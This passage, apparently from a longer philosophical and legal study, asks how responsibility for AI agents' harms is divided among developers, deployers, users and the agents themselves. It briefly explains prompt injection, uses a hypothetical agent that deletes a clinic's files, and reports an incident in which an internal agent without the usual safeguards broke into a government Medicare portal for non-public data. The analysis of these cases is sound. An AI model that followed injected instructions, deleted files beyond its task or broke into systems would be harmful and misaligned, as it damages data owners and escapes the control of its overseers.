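| Delete the clinic's folder | Both complied | Sufficient for the loss |
| Free up some storage space | The planning agent ordered the folder's deletion, and the filing agent complied | Contributed to the loss |
| List the old files | The planning agent passed this on, and the filing agent deleted the files | Contributed to the loss |

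An order to delete the folder is as strong a cause of the deletion after passing through ten compliant agents as it would be if the bookkeeper had typed it into the storage software. When an agent departs from its instructions, the bookkeeper's connection to the loss weakens, as A's did when the fuse went out. Earlier human actions usually help explain the departure. For example, the deployer may have given the filing agent permission to delete files when it only needed to read them. That makes the deployer a contributor, but the bookkeeper's connection would be equally weak if the departure had come from a fault that nobody could have prevented.

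The ambiguity of "normal" also matters for AI agents. Suppose the filing agent often deletes files that it should only list. If "normal" meant frequent, the agent's unreliability would make its users more responsible for the damage, even users who could not have known about the problem. Intended or permitted behaviour is therefore a better standard. A user who knows the agent is unreliable is still more responsible, but because they could foresee the harm.

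Kaiserman's probability measure has the awkward result that a developer in such a chain can reduce its contribution to each loss by shipping a worse product. Suppose the clinic loses its files only when a vague request meets a defective agent. Four requests in ten are vague, and one agent in ten has the defect, independently of the request. The probability of a loss is 0.4 given the defect and 0.1 given a vague request, so the defect contributes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the request 0.2. If the developer becomes careless and four agents in ten have the defect, the two contributions become 0.5 each. The number of losses would quadruple, but if the developer paid in proportion to its contribution, its total bill would be only two and a half times as large.

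An outsider can also interfere with a chain by hiding instructions in a document that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection. If the agent simply follows the hidden instructions, the case is closer to hypnosis than to coercion. The outsider can be fully responsible for the deletion without this excusing the deployer, which may have let an agent that reads strangers' documents erase its clients' files. But the attack may weaken the deployer's causal connection to the deletion, because a stranger's crime is not a normal part of storing files.

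### The agent's share

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives a reason to doubt that an AI agent is itself morally responsible, even if it can plan and choose. Being morally responsible means being a suitable target of reactions such as praise, anger or punishment, and there is no point in directing these at something they cannot affect. The chapter argues that AI systems currently lack the capacity to be affected in this way. That capacity alone would not make them responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

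The chapter doesn't rule out that machines could be responsible in the future. If a scientist replaced a person's cells one at a time with microchips that did exactly what the old cells did, it is not obvious that the person would stop feeling pain. So pain may not require living tissue.

In a fixed-sum model, the agent's status affects everybody's share. Suppose the agent's choice was a fourth necessary condition in pattern (a), in which all the lapses were needed. The Shapley value then divides the $90,000 loss as follows:

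| Treatment of the agent | Developer | Deployer | User | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that bears nothing | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| An agent whose share nobody can collect | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| An agent whose share passes to the deployer | $22,500 | $45,000 | $22,500 | $0 |

If nobody can collect the agent's share, each party saves $7,500 at the clinic's expense by persuading a court that the agent made a decision of its own. Passing the share to the deployer protects the clinic, and the law has reasons for imputing one party's fault to another. But the deployer's $45,000 then no longer measures what the deployer did. A moral version of the rule would have to explain why the share goes to the deployer rather than to the developer that trained the agent or the user who instructed it.

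If we treat an AI agent as a tool, the deployer is responsible for how it chose and configured the agent, but not automatically for every defect in it. This is the simplest treatment for present systems. It would be harder to defend if an agent met the conditions for responsibility, because we would then be leaving out a responsible party to keep the others' shares high.

If responsibility has no fixed total, we can judge the people involved without first settling the agent's status. If the agent departed from its instructions, the user's causal connection to the loss is weaker, whether the agent is a responsible being like B or an unthinking cause like the lightning. Even if the agent were fully responsible, the developer's skipped test would be just as closely connected to the loss.

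### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, in which an AI system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reconstructs their view, people are responsible for a course of events only if they still control it after it has begun. On this view, nobody can control what a learning system decides by itself, so it would be unfair to punish its makers or users for the result.

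A responsibility gap is different from failing to find the culprit. Whoever dropped the chewing gum that sticks to your shoe is responsible even if you never discover who it was. A gap is also different from the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. The chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its doors open, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out each person's part.

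The argument from control is that the programmer, the manufacturer and the user, considered separately, each had too little control to be responsible. It doesn't depend on responsibility having a fixed total. But people also describe gaps in a way that does. They say the agent made the decision, so most of the responsibility belongs to it, and because it can't bear responsibility, that portion belongs to nobody. On this reasoning, even if the developer was plainly negligent and its share is 20 per cent, the other 80 per cent is missing. Without a fixed total, nothing is missing, and we only have to ask whether 20 per cent is the right assessment of the developer.

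The chapter describes a soldier who orders a semi-autonomous drone to fire and kills the wrong person, because a manufacturing defect made the drone misidentify the target. Most people would hold the soldier less responsible than one who used a pistol. The soldier's responsibility need not have moved to anyone or anything else, because the soldier believed false information and may have had good reason to. Relying on a misprinted map would have provided the same excuse. The case therefore doesn't show that no human responsibility will be left when machines make every decision, though it encourages that thought.

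It is doubtful that responsibility requires control. An officer who gives a gun to a child soldier can't control whom the child shoots, yet is responsible if the child kills civilians. A driver with epilepsy who knows a seizure might come is responsible for a crash during one. Both knowingly risked that kind of harm. Kaiserman makes a related point about a doctor who skips mandatory training on a drug and later harms patients with it. The doctor could not have known better when prescribing, but could have attended the training. A deployer is in a similar position if it can't stop a filing agent's deletion, which takes seconds, but could have withheld deletion permission months earlier.

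The chapter names the user, such as the commander who deploys a weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious candidate for responsibility. That seems wrong for the bookkeeper, who probably had less choice about the software than either company and knew less about its faults. The chapter also concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

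### Kiener's responsibility abundance

Kiener has an answer for those remaining cases, because on his account a person can be responsible without fault or foresight. He understands responsibility as answerability and holds that two conditions are enough for it:

- **Causation.** The person caused the harm or causally contributed to it.
- **Obligation.** The person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

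He calls this strict moral answerability. He models it on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every care and, through bad luck, runs over a child. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, so this driver meets both conditions and owes the child's family an answer. He can answer briefly that he did his best but failed for reasons beyond his control. The family is entitled to hear that from him even if they already know it. Strict legal liability is harsher because evidence of due care makes no difference to it, whereas the lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

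Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Kiener defends his view with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason still applies, so we should do the next best thing. Parents who fail to take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver meant to avoid hitting anyone but failed. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would show disrespect and add to the harm. Answering the family is at least part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

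He then applies the two conditions to a self-driving car. Carol is an engineer who developed its software, Dan operates the car, and neither is at fault.

| What happens | Who is answerable for the crash |
|---|---|
| An anomaly in Carol's system and Dan's settings each make the car accelerate, and either would have caused the crash | Carol and Dan |
| Dan's settings make the car accelerate, and Carol's backup system would have malfunctioned with the same result if they had not | Dan |
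| Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan's new tyres grip badly in the wet; the crash needed both | Carol and Dan |

Real cases involve many more people, each with obligations attached to their role. Test engineers must try out unusual conditions, interface designers must make warnings clear, and executives must not let commercial goals crowd out safety. Since nearly everybody who builds or runs an AI system is obliged to guard against its typical harms, nearly everybody who contributed to such a harm is answerable for it. Kiener concludes that AI produces "responsibility abundance" rather than a responsibility gap.

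Abundance creates its own dilemma, because holding everybody answerable is not feasible when there are so many people, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution, which builds on earlier work by Kiener and by David Enoch, is for somebody to take responsibility voluntarily. Critics object that nobody can become responsible just by saying so. But if the volunteer was strictly answerable all along, the declaration doesn't need to create responsibility. It only allows others to question the volunteer first without injustice.

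I would put less weight on the dilemma than Kiener does.

An inquiry can easily collect written statements from dozens of people. Kiener also accepts that it can be appropriate to approach the more responsible people first, which gives investigators a reason to choose some over others. Questioning Carol before Dan doesn't make her answer for his part, because he still has to answer for it himself. Singling people out is most clearly unjust when the few chosen have to pay all of a fixed bill.

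The backup case is a more serious problem. The victims' families would surely want Carol to explain why a safety system would have sped the car up, but under the causation condition she doesn't owe them an answer for the crash. Kiener could plausibly say that she is answerable for the defective backup instead. But then much of what investigators need to learn falls outside answerability for the harm itself.

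Kiener considers the objection that people who worry about a gap are worried about blame, and that having plenty of answers doesn't give them anyone to blame. He replies that if everyone answers as they should, it is unclear why we would still need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. This is convincing for faultless harm, since any blame for it would be undeserved. It doesn't settle whether blame has a fixed total when someone was at fault. For example, Carol and Dan could both owe a full explanation while each deserved half of the blame.

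### Full responsibility by default

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi made a bolder proposal for networks of people and programs whose interactions are harmless one by one but add up to something bad. He would assign full moral responsibility, by default, to every node that was causally relevant to the result, regardless of intent. Particular nodes could then show why the default should not apply to them. If a developer, a deployer, a user and two AI agents all contributed, the starting total would be five.

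Kiener asks whether each person had a prior obligation, whereas Floridi starts from causal relevance and considers exceptions afterwards. Floridi draws partly on strict liability and partly on back-propagation, which corrects a neural network's error by adjusting connections throughout it. If people know that they will all be responsible, each has a reason to take care. That is a good reason to adopt a rule, but it doesn't show that the bookkeeper was fully responsible before anyone adopted it. The default is also unfavorable to people with little power over the network of contributors, because they have to argue for an exemption.

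Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, doubts that AI has created a new problem here, and argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agent an AI system is. According to an earlier abstract, *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), the gap becomes the problem of many hands if AI systems are not responsible agents. If they are, we should understand them through the idea of a collective that is responsible as a whole. On this view, AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training.

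Neither reduction settles whether responsibility adds up to one. Many hands might each be partly or fully responsible, and a collective's responsibility might or might not reduce its members'. Kaiserman gives a reason to think a collective's responsibility doesn't reduce its members'. In one case, a man kills to further the aims of a terrorist organisation, though nobody in it encouraged him. In another, the organisation has revoked his membership without his knowledge. The organisation may be responsible for the death only in the first case, but the killer's own connection to the death is the same in both. By the same reasoning, an engineer's responsibility for a skipped test wouldn't shrink just because a company, or a collective of people and AI systems, was also responsible.

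### Finding the agent at fault

These accounts are of little use if investigators can't tell which agent did what. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could work this out from logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people had marked the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive error. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* later raised the step accuracy to as much as 36.2 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

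The benchmark's definition of fault will matter longer than its scores. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and when there are several such errors, the earliest counts. In pattern (a), correcting any one of the lapses would have saved the records, so only the first counts as decisive. In pattern (b), any one lapse was enough to cause the loss, so no single correction would have helped and there is no decisive error. This definition is reasonable for engineers who want to know where to start repairs, but a court that relied on a perfect score on this benchmark to assign responsibility would be assuming that only one contributor was responsible.

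Identifying an agent only shows investigators which software acted. To connect the filing agent with the deployer's mistake, they also need a record of who configured it, which permissions it had and what instructions it received.

### The Medicare portal

These questions arose in an Australian incident that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at someone's request. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or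 personal information.

According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company's agent accessed a Services Australia portal during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI was therefore developer, deployer and user at once, with no other firm in the chain to pass responsibility to. Services Australia was arguably the other contributor, because its portal had a flaw that let the agent run instructions on the server without an account or password.

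If the breach needed both OpenAI's conduct and the flaw, the Shapley value gives each organisation a half. OpenAI's share changes with the list of contributors:

| Who counts as a contributor | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Services Australia | 1/2 |
| The agent as well, with a share of its own | 1/3 |
| The agent as well, with its share passing to OpenAI | 2/3 |
| OpenAI separately as developer, deployer and user, plus Services Australia | 3/4 |

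The breach is the same in each of these rows. Kaiserman's approach avoids the problem of counting roles, but it has trouble with the portal's security flaw. If leaving the portal insecure was improper, the flaw was a cause and OpenAI's conduct only contributed to the breach, so OpenAI is less responsible than if it had breached a well-defended site by itself. By that reasoning, burglars would be less responsible for a theft when the owner had carelessly left the door unlocked. Zimmerman's view doesn't reduce responsibility in this way, which seems better here.

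A responsibility gap is hard to find in this case. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the breach when it happened, so nobody was in a position to stop the agent that day. The company's security team had documented the breach only by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. But the company had earlier chosen to run an agent without the usual safeguards and decided how closely to monitor it, and unauthorised access is a foreseeable result of such decisions. The request to research medical spending is much more weakly connected to the harm, like the bookkeeper's request for more storage space.

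Both organisations have had to answer for their parts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). According to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response, and promised to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator requested them, and these were still needed despite OpenAI's apology.

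The documents also concern a separate outcome, the delay in telling the government. Information Age reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia almost a month after documenting the breach. The email then went unnoticed for about a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. Neither the agent nor the flaw in the portal contributed to that delay, so responsibility for it would have to be divided differently from responsibility for the breach.

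## How people divide blame in experiments

Philosophers who reject a fixed total often appeal to what most people would say about a case, such as two assassins who each fire a fatal shot. Psychologists have asked people similar questions, and whether the answers add up to 100 per cent depends heavily on whether the question requires them to.

### Separate ratings and forced percentages

Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, where they asked the same 144 people to assign blame both with and without a fixed total. Participants read a story based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which one company made all the decisions about installing a faulty oil rig, another installed it, and a third owned it. They first rated how much each company was to blame, on separate scales from 0 ("not at all") to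 100 ("entirely"). They then had to divide exactly 100 per cent of the blame among the three.

| Company | Average separate rating | That rating as a percentage of 186 | Average share when shares had to total 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the decisions | 79 | 42 | 44 |
| Installed the rig | 61 | 33 | 32 |
| Owned the rig | 46 | 25 | 22 |
| Total | 186 | 100 | 98, presumably because of rounding |

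Blame ratings in the first task totaled 186 on average, so the participants can't all have been dividing 100 points. People who gave one company a higher rating also tended, weakly, to give the others higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.17. If they had been dividing 100 points, more blame for one company would have meant less for the others.

The forced shares are close to what we get by scaling the separate ratings down so that they total 100. They preserve how blame compares between the companies but not the level of blame. The order of the tasks may partly explain the match, because everyone had already rated the companies separately and could work out the shares from those ratings.

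People may divide responsibility differently between two contributors than among more. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* (Nordbye and Teigen, 2014) reports that Teigen and Brun (2011) found that ratings of two contributors tended to add up to 100 per cent. With more than two contributors, people abandon this pattern unless researchers tell them to hand out a fixed number of points. *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives* (Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco) used a task with a fixed total, in which group members divided responsibility for an outcome among themselves.

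In a study by Nordbye and Teigen, students did not divide a fixed total of responsibility between two chess players, although the players' average ratings added up to about 10, the top of the scale. Before the 2013 World Chess Championship, 30 Norwegian students imagined wide and narrow wins for Magnus Carlsen and for Vishy Anand, and rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. Carlsen averaged 5.93 and Anand 4.57, a total of 10.5. The students also rated the players' support teams, the local conditions and chance, and that total excludes any responsibility they gave to these. Both players also got higher ratings for wide margins than for narrow ones, so a higher rating for one did not mean a lower rating for the other.

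Other pairs' scores add up to well over 100. In two further experiments by Gantman and colleagues, a company chairman decided on a programme that harmed the environment and a vice president carried it out. Their average responsibility scores were 78 and 77 in the first experiment, and 73 and 64 in a larger repeat. These scores combine ratings of blame and intent, and two people's intent ratings need not add up to a fixed total. Still, participants gave both men high scores even though the blame scale ended at "all of the blame".

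Some psychologists treat totals above 100 per cent as a mistake. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley asked academic co-authors and MBA students how much of their group's work they had done themselves. The claims routinely added up to more than 100 per cent, and the excess grew with the size of the group, partly because people notice their own contributions more than other people's. "Over-claiming" is the right word for a workload, because if one author wrote a paragraph alone, the others did not write it. Applying the same standard to blame for an oil spill would assume, without argument, that shares of blame must also add up to 100 per cent.

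### Pivotal and critical contributors

If people don't simply divide a total, their ratings must depend on something else. Research on team games points to two factors, which are whether a person's contribution was pivotal and whether it was expected to be critical. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, illustrates both with a Kentucky council election in which a candidate told his wife not to bother voting and then tied with his opponent on 669 votes. Her vote was pivotal because it would have changed the result, but neither of them had expected it to be critical, meaning that before the count they did not think a good result depended on it.

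*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) tested both factors on 40 people recruited online. Participants judged contestants in a game show, who each had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. Some teams won only if every player succeeded, some needed just one success, and others had mixed rules. Participants rated how responsible one player, A, was for the team's result, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

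The researchers measured pivotality with Chockler and Halpern's score, which falls as more changes are needed before a player would make a difference. For criticality, a player whose success the team needed scored 1, and players who could replace one another split 1 equally. The first set of games in the table holds criticality constant, and the second compares players who were equally pivotal.

| Set of games | Criticality | Pivotality | Average rating of player A |
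|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/3 | 48 |
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 82 and 90, in two games |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| Second | 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Second | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

Pivotality and criticality both mattered. Across all the games, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.77 for pivotality alone, 0.67 for criticality alone and 0.90 for a weighted combination of the two.

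In the records case, one factor is high and the other low in each pattern. In pattern (a), where the agent needed all three lapses to erase the files, the bookkeeper was pivotal because the bookkeeper's care would have saved them. But care by either of the other two parties would also have saved them, so the bookkeeper was not very critical. In pattern (b), where any one lapse was enough, the files were safe only if all three parties were careful. Each was therefore fully critical, but none was pivotal once the others had been careless.

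In the games that match these patterns, every player failed. Participants held player A more responsible when the team had needed everyone to succeed, as in (b), than when it had needed only one success, as in (a). Chockler and Halpern's score reverses this ranking. Kaiserman's measure matches the participants' ranking, though his reason is that each lapse in (b) was sufficient for the loss.

Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people do not restrict themselves to dividing a fixed sum. Their new experiment can't establish this by itself, because participants rated only one player in each team, so there is no total to check. They also rely on *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), which used asymmetric teams to separate the effect of causal structure from simple dilution of blame. One team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. Participants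 blamed A more when only C succeeded than when only B succeeded, although three players failed in both cases.

An equal split among the three who failed can't explain that difference, but the Shapley value can. It gives A a share of 1/6 when C succeeded and nothing when B succeeded, because B's success had already made up for A's failure. The experiment therefore rules out an equal split, but not every model with a fixed total. The separate ratings for the oil companies are better evidence on whether blame has a fixed total.

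### Mock jurors and the AI system's share

A jury's shares of blame must add up to one because the verdict form requires it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* had 199 US participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, fill in such forms for harms involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, which gave 398 records. In the scenarios, a scammer used a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition followed a weight-loss plan, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel, and an AI system deleted a shop's data.

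The data-loss scenario resembles the records case, except that the victim was careless too. A shop owner let a neighbour use his server and ignored two emails recommending backups. The neighbour asked an AI system to fix his slow website without mentioning that the server also held the shop's data. To free up space, the system deleted ordering and delivery data more than a week old. Most of the deleted data belonged to the shop, which lost $100,000. The system's maker could easily have made it ask permission before deleting data.

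The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system is not a legal person and divided 100 per cent among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault again.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants (36 per cent) who passed the checks in both scenarios gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. The system got a share in about 37 per cent of records for the data loss and 40 per cent for the leaked novel, but in only 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the diet. One participant gave the system 65 per cent for the data loss and put no separate blame on its maker, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".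 Jurors who divided blame this way could help a deployer shift responsibility onto its agent.

The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it against two baselines. These are easiest to see in three participants who began by dividing blame for the leaked novel in the same way, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI system. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if his own share is deducted and both defendants can pay.

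| Participant's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167: the deployer takes all of the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 |
| P099: all three shares grow in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | $88,000 |
| P033: the victim and the user take more | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 |

P167's answer matches the absolute baseline, in which the deployer absorbs the AI's whole 15 per cent. P099's matches the proportional baseline, which divides each remaining share by the 85 points left, so the victim's 10 becomes 10/85, or about 12 per cent. P033's matches neither. Even compared with the proportional baseline, it gives the victim 13 points more, the user 4 more and the deployer 17 fewer, which leaves the deployer with less fault than it had when the AI system shared the blame. Under P033's division the victim would recover $75,000, the same amount the two defendants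 would have paid on their original shares if the AI's 15 per cent had gone uncollected.

Against the absolute baseline, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had given the AI system a share. It went to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. Against the proportional baseline, it leaked in 26 of 95 records, to the victim in 10, to the user in 13 and to both in 3. (Two records drop out because they had given the AI system all of the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up.)

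The absolute baseline assumes that a deployer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee. The researchers use this assumption to define leakage without fully committing to it. More than forty of the 71 records show no leakage on the proportional baseline, so they are not evidence that anyone's view of the victim or the user got worse relative to the deployer. P099 may have thought equally badly of the user in both phases, but had to write 41 instead of 35 because the shares still had to total 100. In court, the extra six points would cost the user money regardless of what P099 intended.

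The 26 records are harder to justify, since the AI system's legal status gives a juror no new information about how careless the victim was. Some of these participants may just have reconsidered the case. The experiment can't show whether they did, because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system on the list both times.

The amounts were less reliable than the rankings. The researchers asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it, and compared the answers with the fault percentages from the second phase. A party with more of these features got at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs. But when two parties had identical features, their shares were within 10 percentage points in only 37 per cent of those pairs.

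In the third phase, a third of the participants learned only rules under which payments change gradually with the percentages. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as no compensation for a victim who is at least half at fault. A calculator showed the payments as participants typed.

Few participants used the percentages to influence where the money went. In the threshold groups, 10 of 258 records moved from one side of the threshold to the other, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was not told about it. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

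The participants who did cross a threshold tended to give other reasons or none. One lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to restore compensation, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised a deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, the figure at which it could owe the whole award, assuming it had promised to keep the data safe, although the scenario mentioned no such promise. The test was weak for some rules. For the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault, only 23 per cent of the records started in the range where the researchers expected jurors to be tempted.

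The researchers propose a narrow change to US law that would make two or more parties jointly and severally liable when they carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause an indivisible harm. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them. Leaked blame often lands on the user, who usually has less money than the deployer, and the rule would protect the victim if the user can't pay. The researchers accept that it might burden small companies and slow innovation. They think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault for an innocent deployer just to protect a victim, because learning about the rule raised the share of answers that gave the deployer some fault by only 0.6 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5, so a modest effect is possible.

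The proposed joint and several liability deals with only part of the leakage. Under P033's figures, the victim could collect $75,000 from the deployer alone, but would still lose the 15 points that moved to the victim. It also does not help the victims in the 23 of 97 records where blame moved only to them.

Real juries might also behave differently. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each decided after reading a paragraph, without hearing evidence or deliberating with others. They also learned in training that conduct counts as legally relevant fault only if the harm would probably not have happened without it. None of the three careless parties in pattern (b) would meet that test, so the results don't show how jurors divide fault for overdetermined harm.

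### Rating people and AI systems separately

The mock jurors' ratings always had to add up to a fixed total. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) instead had participants rate each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In their scenario, an AI system hacks into bank accounts after interacting with a user. About 160 people read one of three versions, which differed in who chose the goal and who chose the method.

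| Version | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 | 134 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 123 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 123 |

The two parties' blame ratings total more than 100 in every version. Between the first and second versions, the user's blame falls and the AI system's rises. The user's lower rating could be explained entirely by the request itself, since asking for money is not as bad as ordering a theft, so the change may not be a transfer of blame. In the third version, the AI system acted far more independently than in the second, yet the user's blame hardly changed. If the system's autonomy shifted blame away from people, we might have expected the user's blame to fall again, though the system's own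 blame did not rise either.

Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the chain. Participants saw the developer as a strong cause of the harm and rated the user as less of a cause than before, but their rating of the AI system did not fall. This is some evidence that naming another contributor can make an earlier one seem like less of a cause, though it concerns causation rather than blame. If everyone's share shrank to make room for the developer, we would expect the AI system's rating to fall too. Learning about the developer may have changed how participants understood the user's part in the harm.

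An AI partner can also make a person seem more responsible for a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human member. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague.

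We can't determine from these results whether the total is fixed. In the first of the four studies, participants used a single slider to divide responsibility between the two members, so giving one member a point took a point from the other. The researchers also did not register their plans in advance.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had chosen the crime, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify what caused the mistake, and participants seem to have assumed that the human was in charge. Neither team ran an experiment that compared a person who acted alone with one who did the same thing alongside an AI system and had participants rate each party separately. Such an experiment would show most clearly whether adding an AI system lowers the blame on people.

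### What the ratings are evidence for

People who separately rate three companies' blame at 79, 61 and 46 don't seem to notice any limit of 100. This is good evidence against the claim that a fixed total is simply part of what people mean by blame. It does not show that the companies deserved blame totalling 186 per cent, because a high rating may express how angry someone is, and another person with the same opinion might use only the lower half of the scale.

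It is also unclear which kind of responsibility people have in mind. Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out that psychologists often treat responsibility as one concept, while philosophers and lawyers distinguish a person's causal role, duties, responsibility for the outcome and liability to blame. People asked how responsible the bookkeeper is could be rating any of these, and the scores for each need not add up in the same way.

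Even a clear majority view could be wrong. More than a third of the mock jurors gave fault to an AI system, and the amount had almost no relation to whether they thought such systems could feel pain or pleasure. If responsibility requires the capacity to be affected by blame, many of these jurors were probably making a mistake. Similarly, a defender of fixed totals could say that people who rate each company separately forget to compare them, and a critic could say that people who divide 100 per cent are only following instructions.

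Experiments have more force against arguments that rest on intuitions. Chockler and Halpern defend their score partly with the intuition that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 one. The team-game results support them when criticality stays the same, but not when every player fails and the rules of the game change. Anyone who still prefers their score for pattern (b) needs a reason other than its fit with ordinary intuitions.

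## Joint and several liability and its alternatives

After a jury assigns percentages of fault, the court still needs a rule for deciding how much each defendant owes. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own fault share. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the whole of an indivisible loss, though the victim can collect it only once. The choice matters little when every defendant can pay. As Barker and Steele argue in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, most of the controversy is about who should bear the loss when one of them can't.

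### One claim under different rules

Suppose the clinic's loss in the records case had been ten times as large, $900,000. A jury finds the developer 10 per cent at fault, the deployer 30 per cent and the user, who is now a self-employed bookkeeper, 60 per cent. If all three have money, the clinic can collect $90,000, $270,000 and $540,000 from them under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it can instead demand the full $900,000 from the deployer. The deployer then brings contribution claims to recover what it paid beyond its share, getting $90,000 from the developer and $540,000 from the bookkeeper. Its final payment is $270,000, the same as under several liability. Each party was liable to the clinic for the full loss, but their final payments still match their fault shares, which total 100 per cent.

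Now suppose the bookkeeper has no money and no insurance.

| Rule | Developer finally pays | Deployer finally pays | Clinic recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $90,000 | $270,000 | $360,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and the clinic collects from the deployer | $90,000 | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and the clinic collects from the developer | $630,000 | $270,000 | $900,000 |
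| Joint and several liability with proportional reallocation | $225,000 | $675,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50 per cent fault | $90,000 | $270,000 | $360,000 |

Under several liability, the clinic bears the bookkeeper's $540,000 share. Joint and several liability shifts that share to the two companies, but if each can recover only the other's own fault share in contribution, whichever company the clinic collects from bears the full $540,000. The developer could therefore end up paying $630,000 with only a tenth of the fault.

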